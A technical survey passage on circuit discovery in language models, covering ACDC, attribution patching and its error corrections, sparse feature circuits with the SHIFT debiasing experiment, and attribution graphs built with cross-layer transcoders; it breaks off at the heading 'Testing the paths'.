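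In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. The hand-made IOI circuit has 1,041 edges at this level of detail.

ACDC's results depended heavily on the settings. With logit difference as the metric, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the correct answer's score improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

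Removing edges one by one also creates a problem when either of two edges is enough to carry a signal. ACDC removes the edge it tests first, because the other compensates, and then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of testing therefore determines which edge stays, and in either order the graph doesn't show that the model has both.

### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

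ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but not for models with about a million edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a linear estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

score of edge e = (value of e on the corrupted prompt − value of e on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂e

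L is the metric, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂e is its gradient on the clean run, or how fast L changes with the edge's value. Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. The method then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks tested and worse on the third.

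The individual scores were much less accurate than this suggests. On a task about completing Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP also can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum before anything is patched, so every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest.

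The linear estimate fails badly when an attention head is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. The share is 0.998 on the clean prompt, where s = 6, and 0.12 on the corrupted prompt, where s = −2. The true change is therefore −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. The method would therefore discard an edge that redirects nearly all of the head's attention.

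Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this happens in practice. They corrected it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. They found a second kind of error when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. A small error in the estimate of either effect can then make an important component's total look close to zero. To address this, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

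*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats the later network as the main source of error. It adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the metric. If this term is about as large as the linear estimate, the estimate may have the wrong sign, so the ratio of the two can flag unreliable estimates. In the saturated example, a single correction would move the estimate only from −0.02 to about −0.10. A multi-step version recalculates the derivatives at points between the two activations, and with five steps it reduced error by up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

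EAP-IG, a widely used successor to EAP, also samples points between the corrupted and clean inputs and averages their gradients. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for finding circuits. Other methods learn a mask over all the edges at once, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these usually find sparser circuits. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few real patching results to correct the other estimates, but warns that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many components change together.

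The choice of method can affect the graph more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components they shared divided by the number of distinct components across both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

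### Whether a circuit holds when the prompt changes

The IOI prompts introduce the two names in one of two orders. In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the BABA order, the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). Wang and colleagues used both orders and drew a single graph for them.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, drew a separate circuit for each prompt instead. Their method, ACC++, looks for the signals that made each head attend where it did, and it needs only one run and no corrupted prompt. The circuits for GPT-2 small split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. Name mover 9.9 appears in both but receives very different signals. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair. That cue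 can't work in the ABBA order, where the correct name comes first, and the ABBA circuit relies on more general signs of repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed the researchers' reliability test for descriptions, so the split into two groups is better established than the explanation for it.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They scored each circuit on a scale where 1 matches the full model's logit difference and 0 is no better than corrupting everything. On GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, nearly as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. The two orders seem to share some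 mechanisms, but a circuit found on ABBA prompts alone would miss part of what the model uses.

Researchers compared 21 pairs of IOI variants, including passive sentences and sentences with three people, across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits worked in both directions for 3 pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for 4. Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" made the circuits fail in both directions in all three models. Across four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions.

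Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy repeated sequences of tokens, and ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens. The 75 resulting graphs differed, but edges found for only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency gave different graphs, as we would expect if ACDC chooses arbitrarily between redundant edges.

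The two results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared, while Rai and colleagues changed the sentence's structure, length or type of label. They suggest that a circuit usually still works when the vocabulary changes but often fails when the form changes. They also show that different-looking graphs are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing their graphs.

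There is less evidence about how the circuit varies with model size. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. But when Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, unlike the name movers in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence, not by the order of the names. So a larger or different model may solve the task with similar kinds of heads, but a researcher would have to find its circuit again and check which prompt changes it still holds for.

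### What the graph gives up

Each node in this graph is a whole component, and components have many roles. The induction heads, for example, normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit they supply a position. An edge between two heads also doesn't specify which of their signals it carries, so the 26-head diagram looks the same for both name orders.

The problem is worse when whole MLP layers are nodes. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks, largely because the circuits contained the same MLP layers. Using single neurons as nodes made the circuits much more specific to their tasks. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits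 of at least half of the other prompts for the task, compared with 89% for whole components. This is one reason to use learned features as nodes instead.

The researcher must also choose the task in advance, and the algorithm will return a single circuit even if the task is poorly chosen. Rai and colleagues gave EAP-IG a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. On Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the model was using different mechanisms for the two tasks, which could not be seen from the combined circuit's high scores. When the researchers first grouped prompts by which edges mattered for them, addition and box prompts fell into separate groups without any labels. This grouping was less reliable at finding subtler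 differences within one task.

A researcher who chooses a task also has to find corrupted prompts for it. This is easy for IOI, where we can swap one name for another without moving the other tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that it is much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps, since there may be no matching sentence that removes only that behaviour. ACC++ doesn't use corrupted prompts, but a researcher still has to choose which output to trace.

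## Circuits of sparse autoencoder features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024, revised 2025), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead of whole components as the nodes of a circuit. The edges still represent causal effects. Marks and colleagues drew these graphs for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters in six layers, and for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than 2 billion parameters in 26 layers.

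### Building the graph

An autoencoder splits the activation vector at each attention layer, MLP layer and stage of the residual stream into features plus an error term. Replacing the vector with their sum leaves the model's output unchanged. Each feature and error term at each token is a candidate node in the circuit. An error node is an entire vector, so it can carry much more information than a feature node, which is a single number.

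Each candidate gets a score called its indirect effect. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", for example, the metric m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a plural-noun feature is then the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that feature's activation set to its value on "The teachers".

Measuring this separately for every candidate would take too long. Attribution patching, the linear estimate described in the previous section, worked well for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations:

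effect of node a ≈ (a on the second prompt − a on the first) × (average of ∂m/∂a over the ten points)

For the saturated attention head from the previous section, a single gradient gave an estimate of −0.02 when the true change was −0.88. Averaging the gradient over ten equally spaced points gives 0.114, so the estimate becomes −8 × 0.114 = −0.91. This better estimate takes more compute because it needs ten gradients instead of one and separate passes for a node and its downstream nodes.

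The method keeps every node whose average effect is larger than a chosen threshold, whether the effect is positive or negative. It then scores each edge from an earlier node u to a later node d:

effect of edge ≈ (change in u) × (∂d/∂u with all nodes in between held fixed) × (∂m/∂d)

Holding the nodes in between fixed means that the edge counts only u's direct influence on d. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

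The last step combines the results from many prompts. If the prompts share a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes, and the method averages each node's effect across prompts. In ordinary text the positions don't line up, so the method adds up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging across prompts. Each feature then appears once, and the graph no longer shows where in the text the feature mattered.

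Ordinary text usually has no matching second prompt, so the method estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero. Zeroing a feature removes everything it contributes, so this measures a broader effect than comparing "teacher" with "teachers", which isolates grammatical number.

### From a noun to its verb across a clause

After "The girls that the teacher sees", the next word should be "have", even though the nearest noun is singular. Marks and colleagues compared such prompts with versions that begin "The girl". In Pythia-70M, the circuit works roughly as follows:

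1. At "girls", features in the early layers respond to a plural noun.
2. At "that", other features respond to the start of a relative clause.
3. At "sees", features respond to the end of the clause, and attention brings the subject's number forward to this position.
4. In the last two layers, features that respond to anything predicting a plural verb raise the score of "have" relative to "has".

The noun features also promote matching verb forms through a simpler pathway, without involving the clause features. Gemma-2-2B has both pathways, as well as features that track whether a whole noun phrase is singular or plural. One such feature is active throughout a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase nested inside it, so it would be inactive on "the teacher".

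In both models, this circuit shares more than 85% of its features with the circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The models therefore seem to process the two kinds of interruption mostly the same way. Because the nodes have narrow meanings, we can also see what signal passes along an edge, which we could not see in the diagram of 26 attention heads.

These readable graphs, however, each account for only about 21% of their model's performance on the task. Marks and colleagues set the thresholds high to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Some are error nodes, which the researchers could label only by their position or by the group they seemed to belong to.

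### How many nodes it takes

Marks and colleagues scored larger circuits by setting every node outside the circuit to its average activation and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it performs only as well as the model with every node set to its average.

| Model | Features and error nodes for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance |
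|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance on the task. The same result required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These scores exclude the first third of each circuit, so they don't test the earliest steps of the account above. That part was excluded because its features respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

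The comparison also favours features because an error node counts as one node however much it contains. When the researchers removed all the error nodes, the model's performance dropped severely, and no number of features fully restored it. Most of this damage came from removing the residual stream errors, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Pythia's dictionaries explained 83% to 99% of the variance in its activations, so even a small unexplained part contained information the model needed.

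Autoencoders can also leave much of a model's activations unexplained. When Li and Subramani repeated their circuit tests on Gemma-2-2B with one autoencoder per layer, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. An earlier draft of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reported that better autoencoders left less of the total effect in error nodes, and suggested that circuits could measure an autoencoder's quality.

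Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neuron baseline was too weak. In an MLP layer, each neuron applies its nonlinearity, and a weight matrix then mixes the resulting activations into an output vector. The earlier comparison treated the coordinates of that output vector as neurons, but nothing in the architecture encourages each coordinate to be meaningful on its own. On the same agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made from the activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs.

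Features still had a small advantage over neurons until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching. About 200 MLP neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and neuron circuits were as compact as feature circuits. So the figures of 1,500 and 50,000 mostly reflect a poor choice of neurons and a noisy way of ranking them.

Features may still be easier to interpret. Human raters gave the features in Pythia's agreement circuit an average score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the neurons in its neuron circuit. But those neurons had the same flaw as the ones in the size comparison, and the raters were machine learning researchers. Arora and colleagues found at least one MLP neuron with a clear role. On most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing its activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But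 they acknowledged that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit could help repair a model. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

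Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that contribute to the classifier's decisions. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. One feature responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They removed 55 of 67 features for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

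The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender score measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four that the classifier labels least accurately.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
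|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
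| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced examples. On Pythia, choosing features by human judgement also worked as well as or better than choosing them automatically using the balanced data. Retraining mattered much more for Gemma, because removing the features had also damaged its ability to recognize professions.

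The concept bottleneck is a simpler baseline that classifies a biography by its similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It beat SHIFT on Gemma before retraining but not after.

### Did the repair need a circuit?

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* replicates the method on Pythia. Removing only the 10 features at the embedding, where the model has only looked up each token, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group. Most of the improvement therefore came from features that may do little more than detect words like "she".

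An even simpler fix was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A classifier on layer 1 then reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% on the worst group. This was about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but it needed no autoencoder. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion gave only 86.5%, so its success depended partly on the choice of layer. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to show whether SHIFT works.

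To delete gendered words, someone must already suspect that gender is the problem. SHIFT can help people discover an unwanted signal they hadn't thought of, and it could matter more when no list of words captures that signal. The post proposes testing whether SHIFT can separate doing what a person wants from doing what merely looks good to them, which would be a much harder test than separating nursing from being a woman.

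The experiment also provides little evidence that the graph's edges are useful. People judged each feature by its activating text and its effect on the output, and the method then removed features one by one from a list, so the same list without edges would have led to the same repair. The experiment does support choosing nodes by their causal effect, since removing random features did nothing.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared causal and statistical ways of choosing which features to remove from the larger Gemma-2-9B. Removing features chosen by attribution, the causal method, reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender, and the model could still recognize names. For bias related to education, removing features chosen by correlation, the statistical method, worked better.

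*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders by replacing the human judge with an attribution score. The result is the share of the possible improvement that an autoencoder achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the SHIFT results above would score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma before retraining. Researchers still use the test, and *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to show that a new training method separates concepts more cleanly in Pythia-160M. But a high score shows that an autoencoder puts the unwanted concept into its own features, not that the features form an accurate circuit.

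### Behaviours that nobody specified

Researchers chose the behaviours for the agreement and classifier circuits in advance, but Marks and colleagues also searched for behaviours automatically in a large collection of text. They selected tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and with high confidence, excluding those it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens. They grouped the remaining examples by the model's activations, the estimated effects of its features or the gradients of its parameters. They then used the same method as before to produce a circuit for each of thousands of groups.

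One group contained sequences to be continued, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combined two mechanisms. Some features respond to counting in general, whether in numbers, letters or Roman numerals. Others respond to a particular token in a repeated pattern, such as a 3 that followed the same word earlier. Together they feed a feature in the last layer that predicts 4 after a list of chapters numbered 1 to 3.

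In another group, the next word was always "to". The model used one set of features after words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another after an object, as in "They asked us to". The two sets mostly stayed separate until the last layer.

Both groups looked like single behaviours until the researchers examined their circuits. This is a clear advantage over graphs of whole components, where nobody could tell from a combined circuit for addition and box-tracking that it contained two mechanisms. But a person still had to label the features to notice the difference. Most of the thousands of circuits have no labels, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating them as an open problem. The examples show that the search can find interesting mechanisms, but they don't establish how often it does.

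In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to in-context learning, a harder behaviour in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of words and their opposites. They studied Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They found features that detect when the prompt has completed an example of a task, and these help activate later features that make the model perform the task. Adding one of the later features could make the model perform the task without any examples.

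Dictionary size is a problem for larger models. Li and Subramani's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 425,984 features. On a typical pair of prompts, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differed in activation and so received a score, which makes gradient estimates manageable. Changing features one at a time takes much more compute, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating the dependencies between features with sparse regression instead. All of these methods also require a set of autoencoders trained for the model, and training them takes a lot of compute.

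## An attribution graph for a single prompt

Sparse feature circuits usually summarize many prompts, and researchers have to estimate their edges from gradients. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that calculates exact edges for one prompt and one predicted token. The edges are exact for a substitute model that the researchers build for that prompt, and they need further experiments to test whether the edges also describe the original model.

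Their first example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model can't simply have memorized the acronym. The tokenizer marks capitalization with a separate token, so "DAG" is a single token. The graph covers the features that affected that token's score.

### Why transcoders allow direct edges

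With sparse autoencoders, a signal from a feature before an MLP layer must pass through the layer's neurons to reach a feature after it. Suppose the only route from feature A to a later feature T runs through a neuron that computes ReLU(A + C − 1), where C is another feature. Raising A from 0 to 0.5 raises the neuron's output by 0.5 when C is 1, but leaves it at 0 when C is 0. The strength of the edge from A to T therefore depends on C, and a real layer has thousands of such neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues make the same point by noting that the gradient of T with respect to A includes the gradient of the MLP layer, which changes with the input.

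A transcoder removes the neurons from the path, so the direct edge between two features on the same token is the first feature's activation times their constant virtual weight. In the example, a transcoder might learn a feature for "A and C together", with edges from A and C and an edge to T. The nonlinearity is now inside a node that a person may be able to label.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits backward from an active feature. They ranked earlier features by how much each contributed to it, kept the largest contributors and repeated the process for each one. For signals from other tokens, they took the attention pattern as given and multiplied each contribution by the attention that token received.

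They tested this on randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small without looking at the text that activated them. For one feature in layer 8, the largest contributions came from features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening parenthesis further back. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons inside citations, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then read the text and found that the guess was right. Hiding the text mattered because someone who already knows what a feature responds to can easily find a circuit that seems to fit.

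Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs on the same logic. Their main additions are error nodes, a pruning method that uses the whole graph at once, and a new kind of transcoder.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

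a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

E_ℓ is the layer's encoder matrix. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output then adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) · a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) · a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) · a_ℓ

D_(1→ℓ) is the decoder matrix through which the features of layer 1 write to layer ℓ, and so on. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

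reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, a is a feature's activation, and ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers set λ and c. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so tanh(0.1) is about 0.10, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is almost exactly 1. The penalty therefore depends mainly on whether a feature is on, and increases little when the feature is strongly on. Without the factor ‖d‖, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the decoder vectors, which would leave the output unchanged. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method at toy scale, describes this loophole.

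The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

The extra decoders take a lot of memory. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a feature in the first needs 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last needs one, for an average of nine. A feature in an ordinary transcoder needs only one, whichever layer it is in. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

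### The replacement model and its local version

The simplest way to use a trained cross-layer transcoder is to replace all the MLP outputs with its reconstructions and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Its attention layers work as usual, but they and the transcoder's features in later layers now receive slightly wrong inputs. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so the errors can grow from layer to layer.

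The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers had selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a replacement that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining why the original made a particular prediction.

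For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which makes three corrections:

1. At every layer and token, it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. These differences become the graph's error nodes.
2. It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt. This is why the graph cannot show how the model chose where to attend.
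3. It also reuses the normalization denominators from that run. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it, and fixing the divisor turns this step into multiplication by a constant.

On this prompt, every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original exactly. This would be true of any transcoder, however bad, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. If none of the 10 million features ever became active, the error nodes would contain the whole of every MLP output. The match shows that the local replacement model was built correctly, but it isn't evidence that the features describe the original model's mechanism.

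A reconstruction can be accurate without error nodes and still use a different mechanism from the network's. Given an input of 3, a network outputs 3 whether it copies the input or takes its absolute value. Changing the input to 3.1 doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but changing it to −3 does. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, use the absolute value function to construct cases in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from that of the network it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

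### How the edges add up

A graph contains four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active on two tokens counts as two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the virtual weight between them.

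This formula follows from how the target's preactivation, its value before JumpReLU, is computed. The preactivation is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream. With attention and normalization fixed, the stream is a sum of pieces, each from a token embedding, a feature or an error node, so the preactivation is the sum of the encoder vector's dot products with those pieces. Each source feature's piece is its activation times a fixed vector, so it contributes its activation times a fixed number, w, to the preactivation.

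To calculate w, we take the decoder vectors that the source writes to the layers before the target, follow them to the target's position and take their dot product with the target's encoder. If the source and target are on the same token, the vectors can travel directly along the residual stream. To reach a later token, they must pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies them by its output-value matrix and by the attention weight between the tokens it connects. Only the part of w that runs through attention changes with the prompt, because the attention pattern does.

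Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, so its edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A second feature contributes −0.4 and an error node contributes 0.3. Leaving aside any constant term, the target's preactivation is

1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4

If the target's threshold is 1, the target is active with a value of 1.4. Removing the first feature would lower the sum to −0.1 and turn the target off, while removing the second would raise the sum to 1.8. *One Nonlinearity Left* checked this kind of sum in a toy network with 8 layers of 96 features, and the edges added up to each preactivation to within rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵.

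An edge estimated with integrated gradients has no such guarantee. The exact calculation is also fairly quick, because one backward pass from a target gives the edges from all earlier nodes. The total work therefore grows with the number of active features.

### Finding the nodes that matter

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues identify the important nodes by calculating each node's influence on the output along all possible paths. Looking only at the largest edges into the output token would miss features that act entirely through other features.

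They first replace every edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total going into the target node, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example above, the three edges become 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, 0.4/2.2 = 0.18 and 0.3/2.2 = 0.14. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

The entries of A give the influence of paths with one step. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence of paths with two steps, because it multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. The total influence is

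B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the formula for a geometric series. Infinite series can fail to converge, but this one always stops. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can have more steps than the network has layers, and every higher power of A is zero.

Suppose the target in the example supplies 0.5 of the output token's input, and the first feature directly supplies another 0.2. The first feature's total influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.54. The second feature works against the target, but its influence still counts as 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 because the calculation uses absolute values. For the same reason, two paths that cancel each other both add to the total. B therefore measures how much a node is involved, while the original edges show the direction of its effect.

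Pruning then takes two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate the influences in the smaller graph. Score each remaining edge by its share of its target's input times the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges until they account for 98% of the total.

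Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. The thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but they make the graph somewhat less complete. For long prompts, the researchers can avoid building the full graph by starting from the output and repeatedly tracing back from the unexplored nodes that have the most influence so far.

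### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalization, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore group them into one supernode.

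The researchers have no fixed rule for making these groups. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a different clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

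The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For each feature in the target group, we add up the shares of its input that come from the source group. We then average these sums, giving more weight to features that receive more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose one target feature gets 90% of its input from outside, including 60% from the source group, and another gets 30% from outside, including 20% from the source group. The edge is

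(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5

The weighting gives less say to a feature that mostly repeats what others in its group have passed to it.

Labelling features also takes judgement. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular tokens, so both are fairly easy to name. The researchers call the late ones "say" features. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and naming them can require looking at their edges as well as the text that activates them. Grouping features makes the diagram much easier to read but hides differences between the features in each group.

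### Reading the DAG graph

In the diagram for the acronym, an underscore stands for a letter that a feature leaves open. Three main paths lead from the words of the name to the answer:

- "Digital" features promote "say D_" features, which raise the score for acronyms that begin with D.
- "Analytics" features promote a "say _A" feature, for acronyms with A in the second position.
- "Group" features do the same for a final G.

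The first two paths meet at a group called "say DA_". All three paths lead to "say DAG" features and to the output. The word features are active on the words themselves and the letter features are active at the end of the prompt, so attention heads have to carry the information between them. MLP layers there then amplify it.

Each word group also has a direct edge to the output. This edge represents information that attention heads carried to the output without passing through another transcoder feature. The model therefore doesn't depend entirely on the sequence of steps in the diagram.

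Two further groups help the model choose the right format. One is active inside acronyms in general, and the other responds to an N at the start of one. Both have positive edges to "DAG". The model has to take the N into account, or it might begin the acronym again.

The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although a person would use it to work out that the first letter is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. If so, the word may matter a great deal to the model even though the graph shows almost no influence from it.

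### Testing the paths

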